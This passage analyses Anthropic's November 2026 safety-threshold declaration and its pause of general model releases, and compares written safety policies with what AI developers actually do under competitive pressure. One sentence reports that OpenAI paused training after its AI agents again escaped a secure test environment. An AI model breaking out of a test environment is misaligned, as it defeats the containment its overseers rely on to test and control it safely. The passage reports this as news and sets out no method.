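By the end of November 2026 Anthropic was holding back on its own after all. On November 10 it told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI research doubling the speed of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition twice since February, and its declaration suggests that the revisions were not a way to avoid ever reaching it.

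On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Fortune had reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents again escaped a secure test environment.

A developer can therefore drop its promise to pause and still pause, so written policies are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Anthropic showed more restraint nine months after its February rewrite than the rewrite alone would have suggested. But a pause in general release is narrower than the old pledge, which covered training, and Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

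Anthropic could afford to wait, since it announced the pause in the same month as its record stock market listing. A developer with a few months of cash left might have decided differently. The pause may also be hard to sustain if OpenAI and Google take Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's firmest promise to delay applies only while it has a significant lead, so it would no longer hold if a rival caught up.
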